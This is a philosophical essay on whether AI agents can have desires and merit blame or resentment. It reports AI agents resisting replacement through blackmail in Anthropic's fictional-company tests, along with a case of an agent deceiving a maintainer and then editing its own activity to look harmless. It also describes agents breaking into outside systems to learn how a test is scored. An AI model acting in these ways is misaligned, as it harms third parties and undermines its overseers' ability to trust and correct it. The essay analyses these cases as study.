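The definition requires the desire to be for what is in fact right, under the description that makes it right. If utilitarianism were the correct moral theory, complete good will would be a desire to maximise happiness. Desires for part of what is right are more familiar, such as the desire to tell the truth, share goods equally or avoid killing anyone. The desire, or its absence, must also explain the act as a way for the agent to get what it wants. If a driver faints at the wheel and hits a pedestrian, he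 may care nothing for pedestrians, but his indifference does not explain the collision.

The desire account requires less for caring than the account behind Tollon's argument that AI systems have no character. Tollon follows Shoemaker, who identifies caring with a disposition to have certain emotions, so that someone who cares about her garden will be upset when frost kills the roses. On that view, Tesber cares about nothing unless it can be upset. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it cares about anything. Altehenger and colleagues choose the desire account partly to avoid claiming that machines have emotions or make moral judgements. They admit that it is controversial and that they largely assume it.

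### Whether a machine can want anything

Philosophers also disagree about what a desire is, so Altehenger and colleagues test Tesber against four theories.

According to the standard functionalist theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Tesber tends to do whatever it represents as an efficient way to make money, and this tendency does not depend on a more basic one, so it seems to desire profit intrinsically. Tesber's inability to put anything into words is a weak reason to deny that it has beliefs, because the same standard would deny beliefs, and therefore desires, to infants, most animals and some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by brain damage. This objection would be even weaker against an agent built on a language model, which produces words constantly, though whether those words express beliefs is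 a further question.

Teleofunctionalists hold that a desire is a state whose proper function is to cause certain behaviour, as a heart's function is to pump blood. Animals get such functions from evolution or learning. A machine could get them from learning or from its designers' intentions. If design could not confer functions, even an android that processed information exactly as humans do would have no desires, a conclusion Altehenger and her co-authors find unacceptable.

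Arpaly and Schroeder hold the reward theory. Suppose Louis is dancing with Ella. She moves her left foot forward, he moves his right foot back, and she smiles. If seeing her smile tends to trigger a learning signal in Louis that strengthens the connection between her step and his, on this theory he intrinsically desires that people smile at him. Many AI systems learn in a similar way. A character in a computer game might adjust its behaviour whenever the human player gives positive feedback, and on the reward theory it would desire that feedback.

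The fourth theory identifies desires with dispositions to feel pleasure or displeasure. It is the least favourable to the view that machines can have desires. Altehenger and colleagues claim only that nobody can rule out that a machine has feelings, because nobody yet knows which physical or functional properties feelings depend on.

The reward theory fits current language models less neatly than it fits Tesber. Developers do train them with rewards, but something outside the model usually decides which attempts earn a reward, and the model no longer learns from rewards in ordinary use. A strict reader of the theory might conclude that a finished model has no intrinsic desires, only habits left over from training. Functionalism avoids this problem because it defines desires by what the system is disposed to do now. It therefore gives the strongest reason to speak of the agent that pressed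 the maintainer as having desires, although Arpaly and Schroeder do not hold that theory.

### When a missing desire explains an act

Tesber's lack of a desire to avoid killing people must also explain what Tesber did, and not every absence explains something. Suppose last year's crops failed because the rains did not come. The crops would also have survived if aliens had given eternal life to every creature on Earth, but nobody would say that they failed because the aliens did not come. Arpaly and Schroeder suggest that an absent cause explains an outcome only if its presence would have made a difference in some nearby possible world, meaning a way things could easily have gone. The lack of rain meets this condition because the rains could easily have come.

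Altehenger and colleagues argue that Tesber could easily have had the missing desire, since a programmer might have put it there or the car might have learned it in a better environment. If the desire had been strong enough, the car would have stopped. They conclude that Tesber's indifference explains the killing and that Tesber is blameworthy.

They use the same point to answer the worry that their account blames too many creatures. Toddlers and dogs also lack many good desires, but their biology prevents them from having sophisticated ones, so there is no nearby world in which they have them. Oddly, this means that Tesber is blameworthy and a toddler is not because somebody could easily have given Tesber the missing desire. That sounds more like a reason to blame the programmer. Their second, better answer is that even if the account did make toddlers and dogs blameworthy, it would do so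 only in a sense that doesn't justify punishment. It isn't outrageous, for example, for a parent to call a three-year-old selfish for grabbing all the biscuits.

### What the maintainer may think of the agent

The conclusion covers only attributability, the sense of responsibility in which an act shows what someone is like. The corresponding kind of blame combines a negative evaluation of the agent with disapproval of what it did, and it doesn't require anger. One person may calmly attribute a strike to greedy lorry drivers and another to stingy managers, and both are blaming somebody. Such blame can also be useful, but Altehenger and colleagues ask whether it fits its target.

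On Arpaly and Schroeder's view, the maintainer might reason that the agent was disposed to do whatever it represented as a way to complete its exercise. Arpaly and Schroeder expect a person of good will to want to tell the truth for its own sake. If the agent had wanted this strongly enough, it would not have invented several people to argue with him, and different training could have given it that desire. He could conclude that its deceptions show a lack of good will and that "unscrupulous" is literally true of it. This argument allows him to disapprove of the agent but does not justify resenting it.

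That verdict depends on what the agent believed was happening. A novelist who invents a forged letter for a plot isn't being dishonest. If the agent believed that the maintainer was a character in an exercise, a lack of concern for honesty toward real people would not explain what it did, because an honest agent might have done the same. On the desire account, that belief would excuse the agent, but AISI could not settle how far the agent held it.

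Other philosophers would let the maintainer go further. Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King argued in 2023 that decision-making algorithms can give certain groups too little weight, and that resentment and indignation can be appropriate responses. They do not use Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, which they think cannot apply to such algorithms. Altehenger and colleagues think the theory can apply to full AI systems, but their conclusion is more cautious.

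### Reactive attitudes without consciousness

Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, takes up the attitudes that Altehenger and her co-authors leave aside. He argues that a functionally sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes, including love, and therefore of moral concern, even if it had no consciousness. He is mainly interested in what future systems could be, but he also draws consequences for current generative AI.

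A certain organisation takes the place of consciousness here. According to de Ruiter (2026), in *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, Antill thinks of an agent's attitudes as structuring principles that align its values, beliefs, goals, will and intentional behaviour. People may then direct reactive attitudes at the agent without first asking what exempts it. Suppose an assistant has promised to keep a user's secret. It turns down easy chances to benefit from telling, warns the user when someone else is about to find out, and changes its other plans to keep the promise. On this view, that pattern would itself be a commitment to the user, not just a sign of one.

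This view has some merit. To resent someone is to see them as having disregarded somebody, and disregard shows in what a person gives weight to. If a man reads his sister's letters and sells the story, she can resent him without knowing how he felt while doing it. But her resentment normally assumes that he is capable of feeling sorry. Smith and Vickers would add that he must have reactive attitudes of his own, including the emotion that belongs to them. Antill needs to show that a person could drop the assumption about feeling sorry and still feel resentment, rather than a disapproval that feels much like it.

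Love is a harder case, because Strawson allows some kinds of it within the objective stance. Showing that people can appropriately love a machine that lacks consciousness is not enough to justify taking the participant stance toward it, unless they love it in a way that involves wanting something in return.

### Whether a will needs experience

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a moral agent must have experiences. In philosophy, a "zombie" is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz argues that algorithms function like zombies and are neither autonomous nor accountable, mainly because they are not sentient. On this view, an agent needs some idea of what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone, so it must have felt something, though not every kind of pain.

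The most thorough reply is Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025). It argues that a moral agent must be able to act intentionally, use moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand why those reasons count, and that none of these abilities requires conscious experience. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack her passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. Similarly, a being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. This would be enough for it to know what it ought to do.

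Véliz could answer that the people in Semler's examples have all had at least some experiences. Semler doubts that a little experience could make so much difference. Ordinary sadness does not teach someone what depression is like, and someone who claimed it did might deserve criticism. People also understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, though nobody can imagine what being an octopus is like. She concedes that her argument is partly speculative, because no existing being understands morality without being conscious.

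Véliz also holds that people act well partly because they imagine the pleasure or pain they might cause. Semler replies that a being without experience could still desire that others do well, and might have fewer selfish desires, since satisfying them would not feel good. Like Tesber's blameworthiness, this reply depends on the assumption that desires need not be felt. Altehenger and her co-authors also reject the claim that desire and quality of will require sentience.

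Semler's argument makes the objection from experience much less persuasive as an argument against attributability, but it does less to weaken the claim that resentment requires experience. She grants that defenders of emotion-based theories of responsibility, such as Strawson's and Shoemaker's, can resist her conclusion. They can accept that a machine without experience acts for moral reasons and still say that resentment demands a kind of recognition the machine cannot give.

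Semler also doesn't think that today's systems are moral agents. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), she argues that existing language models and reinforcement learning systems lack mental states, and so cannot act intentionally. She reaches this conclusion whether having beliefs and desires means having internal representations or behaving in ways that beliefs and desires best explain. Altehenger and her co-authors expect the second kind of view to favour machines, since people can often predict what a system will do by supposing that it wants something. So these philosophers agree that experience is unnecessary, but disagree about whether any machine now has a desire. Settling that would require finding out how far such predictions hold up when circumstances change.

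### Whose will the conduct expresses

A sceptic may accept that the maintainer encountered someone's will but deny that it was the agent's. When a company sets its recorded messages to make cancelling a subscription difficult, a caller who feels insulted by the recording is reacting to the company. Whatever looks like an attitude in an AI system may likewise come from its makers. *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), published on the Blog of the APA, points out that if this were so, people would have reactive attitudes only toward other people, and there would be nothing special to investigate. But it doubts that people's emotions toward machines are responses solely to the designers.

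One reason for doubt is that the complaints are about different things. According to de Ruiter, the philosopher Andrew Rebera observes that when a self-driving car hits someone, its designers are responsible for allowing the accident, not for harming the victim directly. The mismatch is greater in the maintainer's case. He can accuse AISI of leaving internet access open and ask whether Anthropic trained its model carefully enough, but neither set out to deceive him. If he resents the attempt to manipulate him, and not the carelessness that made it possible, no human involved had the attitude he resents.

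This does not establish that the agent had it. If a careless quarry company sets off a landslide that destroys a house, the owner may find that nobody in the company wanted the house destroyed, but that gives him no reason to think the hillside did. Similarly, the lack of a fitting human target doesn't show that the agent is one, so evidence that the agent had desires has to come from its own conduct. If there is such evidence, the maintainer need not choose between blaming the agent and blaming people. Altehenger and her co-authors note that Tesber's blameworthiness is compatible with blaming its designers or users as well.

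The idea of a borrowed will is more convincing when somebody wanted what the machine did. If an army builds a drone to kill indiscriminately, the drone's conduct directly expresses the army's malice, even if it also expresses the drone's own desire.

### Desires that somebody else installed

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would not be responsible, because of where its character came from. They use Alfred Mele's theory of autonomy, on which a person's history matters as well as her present state. If scientists secretly gave a woman new values overnight and she could not get rid of them, she would not be autonomous when she acted on them, however well she reasoned. Hakli and Mäkelä think every robot is in her position, since engineers design its goals and it cannot shed them.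 They mean this as a point about what robots are, so progress in engineering would not affect it.

Altehenger and colleagues reply that philosophers who discuss manipulation are mostly asking whether someone deserves to suffer harmful blame. If a terrible childhood or evil neuroscientists made a man ruthless, that history may make it unfair to punish him for his ruthlessness, but it does not make him any less ruthless. This seems right about attributability. People recognise cruelty in others long before they know its source, and learning the source usually explains the cruelty without removing it.

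History may matter more for resentment, because people often soften when they learn what someone has been through. The comparison between training and manipulation is imperfect, though. The woman in the example had values of her own before the scientists replaced them, and losing them is part of what makes her case disturbing. A model has no earlier self for training to override. In that respect, it is closer to a child, who also starts life with desires she did not choose and learns others from people she did not choose. Altehenger and her co-authors mention that machine learning can likewise give a system desires that its makers did not program.

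Hakli and Mäkelä would point out that a child can later examine her values and reject some of them, while a robot cannot change the values it has. This is a better argument than the one from origins, but it makes history less important than they suggest. If a future system could revise its goals in response to criticism, its origin in a laboratory would not seem a good enough reason to exempt it. A system that could not do this would be exempt because of that inability, as a human being would.

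### Blackmail in an invented company

None of these arguments settles whether any actual system shows disregard for people. Tesber's indifference is part of the story, but we have to infer a real agent's desires from its conduct, and other explanations may fit that conduct just as well.

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested this kind of conduct by giving sixteen models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, messages showed that an executive was about to replace the model with another system and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. These figures do not describe the models' successors.

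The researchers also varied the agent's situation. Either the threat of replacement or a conflict between the company's plans and the agent's assigned goal could be enough to cause harmful conduct. Without either, the blackmail all but disappeared. Telling the agents not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not end it. In some runs, a model wrote in its reasoning that blackmail was wrong and then did it anyway.

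In Arpaly and Schroeder's terms, this looks like indifference rather than malice. Someone who wanted to hurt the executive would not have needed anything to gain from it. The agents did not harm him when they had nothing to gain, but his interests did not stop them when they did.

The models may also have been playing a part. They had learned from a great deal of fiction about machines that resist being switched off, and the instructions gave each of them a name, a job and a goal. An actor who plays a blackmailer shows nothing about his own regard for people. One result counts against the simplest version of this reading. Somebody who was only acting should be more willing to commit blackmail when he thinks that nobody will get hurt, but Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that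 it was being tested.

The result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote. A model that suspects a test may behave well to pass it, and a model playing a character may write "this is real" because the character would say so. A better experiment would keep the scenario's text the same and change whether the model treats the people in it as real. Researchers can sometimes do this by finding the internal activity that goes with suspecting a test and strengthening or suppressing it. If the model still resorted to blackmail when it treated the executive as a real person and did not suspect a test, the comparison with acting would be much weaker.

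The models may only have been continuing a familiar pattern. A secret affair and an approaching deadline belong to a kind of story that usually ends in blackmail. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their scenario placed the important facts close together, which might have prompted the model to use every detail. One could test this explanation by hiding the affair among hundreds of dull messages, or by writing a scenario in which the executive has just as much to lose but nothing resembles a thriller. If the harm depended on the style of the story and not on what the agent stood to gain, there would be little reason to attribute a desire to the agent.

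On the functionalist theory, a system that learned its behaviour from text may still desire something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring it about. So it matters what the system does when its first attempt fails. A system that only completes a familiar story should do badly once the story stops being familiar. One that tries a second method, and then a third that no story suggested, is behaving as if it wants the result. The agent that pressed the maintainer did something similar when one false identity was not enough, so its conduct is harder to explain as the continuation of a pattern than a single threatening email would be.

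### Agents that pursue a score

An agent may also do harm because it is pursuing a high score, as its training may have taught it to do. Suppose AI agents taking a cybersecurity test break into an outside company's systems to find out how the test is marked, with no wish to damage anything.

The agents were pursuing a score, which shows no ill will but is compatible with indifference. Travis has nothing against the man in the lane either. On the desire account, someone who breaks into other people's systems to learn how an examiner awards marks shows a lack of good will if they give the owners' interests no weight. A case like this may therefore still support people who want to blame AI systems.

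Ignorance could count against attributing indifference to the agents. If they did not represent anyone as having a stake in the systems they entered, or took the whole network to be part of the exercise, their conduct would not show how they would treat people whose interests they recognised. Because the agents were in a test, such a mistake is a reasonable possibility, as it was for the maintainer's agent.

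To separate these possibilities, researchers could build a closed environment in which an agent can reach a score by several routes, and check that it correctly identifies who each route would harm. They could then keep the score the same and vary only the harm to other people. An agent that chose the harmful route as often as the harmless one would be indifferent in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense. An agent that preferred the harmful route, with nothing to gain by it, would show something closer to ill will. An agent that accepted a lower score to spare someone, even when it had no sign that anyone was watching, would give evidence of good will. The researchers would also need to reword the task many times, because if a small change in wording made a considerate agent ruthless, the wording would explain its conduct better than any desire of its own.

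## The case from what blame does and how people respond

Experiments like these may not settle for a long time whether any AI agent disregards people. Some philosophers think people can decide whether to blame AI systems without waiting for the answer. One way is to ask what blame achieves and whether blaming a machine would achieve the same things. Another is to hold that a being's moral standing comes from how people treat it.

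In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask what blame achieves. They set aside the claim, which they defended with Schulte, that Tesber the self-driving taxi is blameworthy. They consider only AI systems that represent the world in some way, have goals, and act on both. Toddlers, psychopaths and many animals do the same, so this alone doesn't show that blaming such systems makes sense. They think it would make sense if blame still did enough of the valuable things it does among people. They count a wide range of responses to wrongdoing as blame, from open anger and silent resentment to calmly unfriending somebody on social media.

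Altehenger and Menges reject retribution as a reason to blame machines, although many people value blame because it helps give wrongdoers what they deserve. They do not think harm to a guilty person is good in itself, and they doubt that blame could harm a machine anyway. Most people find blame unpleasant and want to avoid it, but current AI systems probably feel nothing, and Altehenger and Menges think it would be anthropomorphic to assume that such systems generally want to avoid blame. They are more hopeful about the other things blame does.

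### Correcting a machine by blaming it

Blame can make people behave better. For it to work on a machine, the machine would have to recognise blame and change in response. Altehenger and Menges describe two ways this might happen. The system could pass complaints to a human supervisor, who would decide whether they were justified and adjust its priorities. Or, after training on many examples of blame, it could learn from blame by itself. Daniel Tigard and Dane Gogoshin had already argued that reinforcement learning might produce machines that respond to blame in this way. Altehenger and Menges see no obstacle in principle, and they think such machines would even have some advantages over people. A machine would not act against what it had learned through weakness of will, and a well-programmed one would not blame its critics in return.

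By contrast, the agent that pressed the maintainer edited its earlier activity to look harmless after the public challenge. This suggests that a system taught through blame may learn to avoid blame without learning to avoid wrongdoing. Parents who punish only the lies they catch may likewise teach a child to lie more carefully.

In *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient, the philosopher Zac Cogley argues that useful robots will have to respond to blame. Fixed rules are not enough for dealing with people, because human behaviour is inventive and hard to predict. Even self-checkout tills need staff nearby to handle unusual cases. People cope with new social situations partly by learning from moral criticism and the threat of rejection, and Cogley concludes that robots would have to as well. He is mainly thinking of military robots that must tell soldiers from civilians.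 Such a robot would need what he calls "machine guilt", a state that represents that it acted wrongly and how seriously, and that changes how it rates its options in future. He supposes that the robot would feel no pain and would have moral abilities only within its own field, much as a program that excels at Go cannot play chess.

This argument shows that the robot must learn from its mistakes, but not that it must learn from blame. Cogley himself mentions Noah Goodall's proposal to teach self-driving cars about crashes by having people score recorded and simulated outcomes as morally better or worse, which they could do without anger.

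Machine guilt might also remove one of Strawson's grounds for exemption, since he exempts anyone wholly impervious to guilt. That depends on what triggers the machine's guilt. Suppose a crowd shouts at a robot for refusing to fire on prisoners. If shouting alone is enough to change its behavior, the robot will fire next time. If the robot could reject this criticism and accept justified criticism, it would be responding to the critics' reasons, and its state would be much closer to guilt.

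### Blame meant for other people

Blame can also start a conversation about whether something was acceptable. When a woman objects to a friend's cruel joke about her, he can explain himself, find out how the joke sounded to her, and apologise. Altehenger and Menges doubted that any AI system of the time could take part in such a conversation, because none could explain or justify its decisions. But they pointed out that discussing a wrong can be worthwhile without the wrongdoer. People still discuss what American slaveholders and German Nazis did, and become better at recognising moral reasons by doing so. Pedestrians could discuss a self-driving car that puts its customers' speed above other people's safety, even if the car understood nothing.

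Protest also works without the wrongdoer's cooperation. By blaming someone, a person can put on record that she or somebody else should not have been treated this way. It makes sense to protest against a cruel dictator who will never hear of it, because the protest is partly for the protesters and their fellow sufferers. Altehenger and Menges conclude that pedestrians can protest against the car's priorities too.

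Both comparisons leave something out. The slaveholders cannot hear anyone's criticism now, but they were people who could have understood it, and they treated others with contempt. After a flood, a town's residents may meet in anger and conclude that the council should have built higher walls, but they do not blame the river. The pedestrians' meeting would be just as worthwhile if the car turned out to be like the river. Whether they are blaming the car or only talking about it depends on whether its priorities are an attitude toward them or just a setting somebody should change.

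Blame also signals what a person stands for. Someone who angrily tells a colleague that his racist joke is unacceptable shows the victim and any bystanders which side she is on. Bagnoli similarly suggests that anger can be justified whatever the wrongdoer's capacities, because it shows the victim that others support them. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Many diners would want to show that they reject racism, and could do so by blaming the robot.

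However, the signal is hard to send on purpose. Altehenger and Menges note that people often blame almost automatically, which makes blame difficult to fake and therefore informative. If a diner berates the robot because she has decided that this would send a good message, she is no longer reacting automatically, so the other diners have less reason to trust the display. It is most convincing if she really is angry with the robot, but then she isn't angry in order to send a signal.

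Finally, people use blame to manage relationships. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that blaming someone means recognising that they have damaged a relationship and adjusting one's attitudes accordingly. Altehenger and Menges take an example from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, whose butler, Stevens, believes in taking the utmost care over the staff plan. If he became careless, his employer could give the task to someone else. If an AI system replaced Stevens and neglected the plan to search for bargains online, the household could stop relying on it and order another. People treat organisations and pets similarly. Donors may give less to Greenpeace after an activist injures spectators at a football match, and an owner may play less with a pet that hurts her.

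This use of blame easily remains possible because it requires little. A sailor also stops relying on a boat that leaks. The household expected the system to put the staff plan first, but may only have predicted that it would. Stevens's employer both predicted that Stevens would do this and demanded it of him, and only a failure to meet a demand gives grounds for resentment. The maintainer can refuse all further changes from the agent's accounts without deciding whether he ever demanded anything of the agent.

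### Useful blame and fitting blame

Altehenger and Menges conclude that people have a reason to blame AI systems, but that other reasons may outweigh it. They also accept that blame is fully appropriate only when it is fitting, deserved and permissible.

They add an argument for readers who think no machine could ever be blameworthy. People commonly object that blaming the innocent is unfair or undeserved, because blame does some harm to the person blamed. If blame does no harm to a machine, this objection doesn't apply, and the benefits might be enough to justify blaming a machine that isn't blameworthy.

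The argument that blame is harmless to machines is hard to reconcile with the hope that they will learn from it. That argument relies partly on machines having no general desire to avoid blame. But on the functionalist theory of desire, a system has that desire if it has learned to do whatever it expects will prevent criticism. Blaming such a system would not necessarily be cruel, since frustrating a desire may do no harm if nobody feels anything. Still, we can be least certain that blame is harmless to the systems that respond to it most.

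Even harmless blame may not fit its target. In a 2000 article on what they call the moralistic fallacy, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against judging whether an emotion fits its object by whether it would be right or good to feel it. Fear of an empty warehouse might make a night watchman do his rounds more carefully, but it would not make the warehouse dangerous.

Altehenger and Menges do not make this mistake, because they treat fittingness as a separate matter. But their argument leaves unclear how much of ordinary blame would remain. The watchman cannot frighten himself by thinking about how useful fear would be. Likewise, if the maintainer believes that the agent had no attitude toward him, he cannot make himself resent it for the sake of the benefits. He can write an angry message, reject the code and tell other people that the deception was unacceptable.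 These acts may be worth doing, and they count as blame on Altehenger and Menges's broad definition, but they are only the outward signs of resentment. If he believes that the agent disregarded him, he may actually resent it, but that belief needs evidence about the agent, which the benefits of blame do not provide.

A defender might reply that the benefits justify the practice as a whole, not each act of blame. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson himself as partly a consequentialist, someone who justifies things by their effects, and this reading can be combined with Strawson's criticism of the optimists. The offside rule in football improves matches, but a referee does not decide whether a player is offside by asking whether stopping play would improve the match. Likewise, the good effects of resentment might justify having the practice, while the practice's own standards determine who merits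 resentment. Those standards concern whether someone showed regard, so whether resentment is merited still depends on the agent. People could try to change what they resent, just as a football league can rewrite the offside rule, but an attitude that did not depend on whether its target had shown anyone regard would no longer be resentment.

### Whether blaming the machine lets people off

Blaming an AI system can also distract from what people did. If the maintainer directs his anger at the agent, he may forget that staff at AISI deliberately gave it access to the open internet. Altehenger and Menges call this a valid worry and make three replies. Other considerations can outweigh their reason for blaming machines, so sometimes people should blame only the designer or the company. In other cases no human is blameworthy, so blaming the machine excuses nobody. And sometimes it matters more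 to respond at once, for example when the robot waiter has ignored a customer who now needs support and the robot's designer is not there.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) collected evidence that bears on the worry in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, which reports three online studies with 1,153 participants in the United States. In the first, 209 people read about Taylor, who was rejected for a programming job by a company's AI system. In the second, 406 people read about a hospital whose system classed Taylor as a non-critical patient although she had common symptoms of a heart attack. In one version she saw a doctor eight hours later and received medication, and in the other she died. The third study, with 538 participants, added cases of kidney failure and of racial discrimination. In every study, the system gave no explanation, an ordinary explanation or a discriminatory one, such as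 that Taylor was a woman. Participants then rated from 0 to 6 how much blame the system, its developer and its user deserved.

Discriminatory explanations led participants to blame the developer more and, to a lesser extent, the user. Across the three studies, these explanations made almost no difference to how much participants blamed the system. This fits poorly with the example of the robot waiter. If people blame machines to show that they reject discrimination, participants should have blamed the discriminatory systems more. However, nobody was watching them fill in the form, so they had little reason to signal anything.

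The researchers also sorted participants by how they explained their ratings of the system. Controlling for the other reasons people gave, the 417 who stressed the machine's own role blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did. They also blamed the developer about 0.3 points more, and blamed the user about as much as others did. If blaming the machine excused developers, these participants should have blamed the developer less. But sorting participants differently gave a small result in the other direction. In the second study, participants whose explanations left out the developer and the user blamed the machine more and both of the others slightly less. In the third, they blamed the user slightly less, but not the developer.

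These studies weaken, but do not eliminate, the worry that people who are angry with a machine will never think of its developer. The studies did not randomly assign participants to blame the machine or not, so the results cannot show how blaming it affected their view of the developer. Participants also had to rate all three parties, which made them think of the developer. A better test would be to ask people whom they blame before naming any candidates, or to let them send only one complaint and see where they send it.

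Blame may also shift to people who had no part in the mistake. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, argue that faulty robots may create expectations about who should put things right, and that people may then blame members of disadvantaged groups who do not do what is expected of them. They mention research on delivery robots, which often rely on construction workers, service workers and passers-by to accommodate them. A customer whose dinner is late might blame a street cleaner for not freeing the robot from a kerb. How often this happens is unknown, and Stedtler and Leventi call for more research.

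### Moral standing that comes from relationships

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, think it is a mistake to decide who matters morally in the usual way, by picking a property such as sentience or rationality and checking whether a being has it. They object that it is hard to know which property counts, and often hard to know who has it. They also think this method gets the order wrong, because people first respond to another being as someone or as something, and only afterwards find in it the properties that seem to justify their response. On this view, a being's moral standing depends on its relation to us and on how we decide to respond to it.

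Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reach this view differently. Gunkel draws on Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person makes a claim on us before we know what that person is like, and extends this idea to animals and machines. Coeckelbergh emphasises language, arguing that the words people already have shape how they see a being, and that declaring it has a certain standing helps to give it that standing.

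Moral standing in this sense means being owed consideration, and a baby has it without being responsible for anything. The view therefore needs a further claim to support blame. According to Lima and colleagues, Coeckelbergh made such a claim in 2009, arguing that people can adapt their reactive attitudes to machines, particularly if the machines appear blameworthy.

People do sometimes get annoyed at machines and hold them accountable. Cogley describes a 2012 experiment in which a robot called Robovie judged a game. The experimenters made sure that every player found more than the required seven objects, but Robovie always insisted that they had found only five. Many players became visibly annoyed and argued with it. Afterwards, 65 percent held the robot accountable to some degree, while nobody held a vending machine accountable. The result suggests that people readily treat a machine as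 answerable without first working out what is inside it. It also suggests that they can badly misjudge the machine, since 71 percent of the players thought Robovie was operating on its own when the experimenters were controlling it from out of sight.

Critics have objected that the relational view makes morality relative and so permits anything. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that standards that people must work out together and keep renewing are still standards. Within a society, a being's moral standing is a social fact that no individual can change at will, and only some statements about it will make sense to other speakers. This answers the charge that the view permits anything, but not Fischer and Ravizza's objection, since a society that refuses to hold women responsible for anything could be stable. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh want to be able to criticise such exclusion, but it is hard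 to see how that society could be wrong about women if their standing consisted in how others related to them.

Another criticism is that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh's account still relies on a being's properties, because how we relate to a being depends on what it is like. They answer that they never meant to do without properties, and that properties still matter as they appear to us within a relationship.

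This answer is hard to apply to resentment. An excuse ends resentment by revealing something that was already true of the other person. Similarly, if the student learned that a single AI agent was behind the accounts, he would probably conclude that this had been true all along, not that they had been several dishonest people until he heard the news. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could say that he has only replaced one appearance with another, but they would then have to explain why he should trust the later one more.

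Barrow objects in *Thinking unwise* that Gunkel's case-by-case approach gives people too little guidance, and that it remains centred on human beings because they do all the assessing. The maintainer's case illustrates the lack of guidance. The student related to the accounts as opponents in an argument, while AISI related to the agent as something to stop and contain. If standing comes from relationships, we need a way to decide which of these relationships counts.

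### Reactions that designers aim for

*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) raises a problem specific to social AI. Developers give these systems traits and ways of interacting that would matter morally in a human or an animal, in order to draw moral responses from people. People often make mistakes about how to relate to others morally, and this design makes mistakes more likely. The paper concludes that the relational view needs a further standard for telling when a relationship really gives a being moral standing.

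Deliberately provoking a reaction does not by itself discredit it. A charity may choose a photograph of a hungry child because it will move donors, and their pity still fits the child. But the photograph looks as it does partly because the child is hungry. If a developer can give a chatbot a wounded tone whether or not anything in it could be wounded, the tone is no evidence either way. Similarly, a developer could give a system such a flat manner that nobody ever resented or thanked it, but the lack of reaction would not show that the system had no will.

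Some reactions to machines clearly depend on the wrong features. Stedtler and Leventi cite a study in which adolescents liked a female robot less when it expressed negative emotions, but liked a male robot more when it expressed the same ones. In another study, men said they liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did so. A robot's apparent sex has no bearing on whether it has regard for anyone, so the participants were probably applying habits formed among people. Shoemaker could dismiss these reactions as signs of a faulty moral sense. Dismissing them is harder for someone who thinks a machine gets its standing from how people relate to it.

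### Who draws the boundary

People's reactions may help to determine who belongs to the moral community, even if they are poor evidence about who should. Bagnoli, writing about human beings, argues that taking the objective stance toward someone helps to put them outside the community, rather than just registering that they are already outside it. Members have the authority to decide whom to treat as one of them and by what standards, and the people they exclude do not. She compares this with the question in democratic theory of who belongs to the people, which nobody can settle by a vote until someone has decided who may vote.

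One of her examples is the treatment of displaced people who arrive at Mediterranean ports, where officials regard them as a security threat. In her view, people who resent being managed this way claim a standing that others have denied them, and such claims can move the boundary. She also thinks reactive attitudes help create the capacities that membership requires. Children can learn from other people's anger that they have hurt someone before they fully understand wrongdoing, so adults who never showed anger might slow children's moral development.

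The argument about children would extend to a machine that came to understand, through people's anger, what it had done to them, but not to one that only learned to avoid the anger. The argument about exclusion is harder still to extend, because the displaced people already have the capacities of members, and exclusion damages lives that matter to them. If an AI system wrote that it resented being managed, imitation could again explain the words, and its developer could train it to complain or to keep quiet. The developer would then be helping to decide who belongs while also shaping the system's plea to be included.

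### Keeping up the objective stance toward machines that talk

If resentment toward AI systems is out of place, people will have to do without it while dealing every day with things that chat, argue and apologise. Strawson may seem to imply that they can't. In his later book *Skepticism and Naturalism*, which McKenna and Russell quote in *Perspectives on P.F. Strawson's "Freedom and Resentment"*, he writes that our disposition to attitudes like resentment is "naturally secured against arguments" that they are unjustified in principle. He also thought people could take the objective stance toward a normal adult only for a limited time.

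Neither claim rules out a lasting objective stance toward machines, because both are about relationships among human beings. The limit on how long people can keep up the objective stance applies to normal adults, because an ordinary relationship with them is possible and holding back from it takes effort. A nurse may look after a patient with severe dementia for years without resenting anything he says. If an AI system has no regard to give or withhold, people who take the objective stance toward it are not holding back from a relationship they could have.

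People who try to stay detached from AI systems will probably still sometimes react to them as they would to a person. Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon observed that people respond socially to computers, for example by being polite to them, without being aware of it. However, in the studies by Lima and colleagues, 174 participants rejected the idea of blaming an AI system and assigned it almost no blame. But they were judging a short story on a form, which is easier than staying detached from an assistant that has just deleted a week's work and then denied it.

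A slip of this kind need not express a belief. People flinch at a film without thinking that the monster is in the room, and someone who snaps at a chatbot may remember a moment later what she thinks it is. If human nature makes such flashes of resentment unavoidable, nobody should be ashamed of them, but they are not evidence that the machine deserved them.

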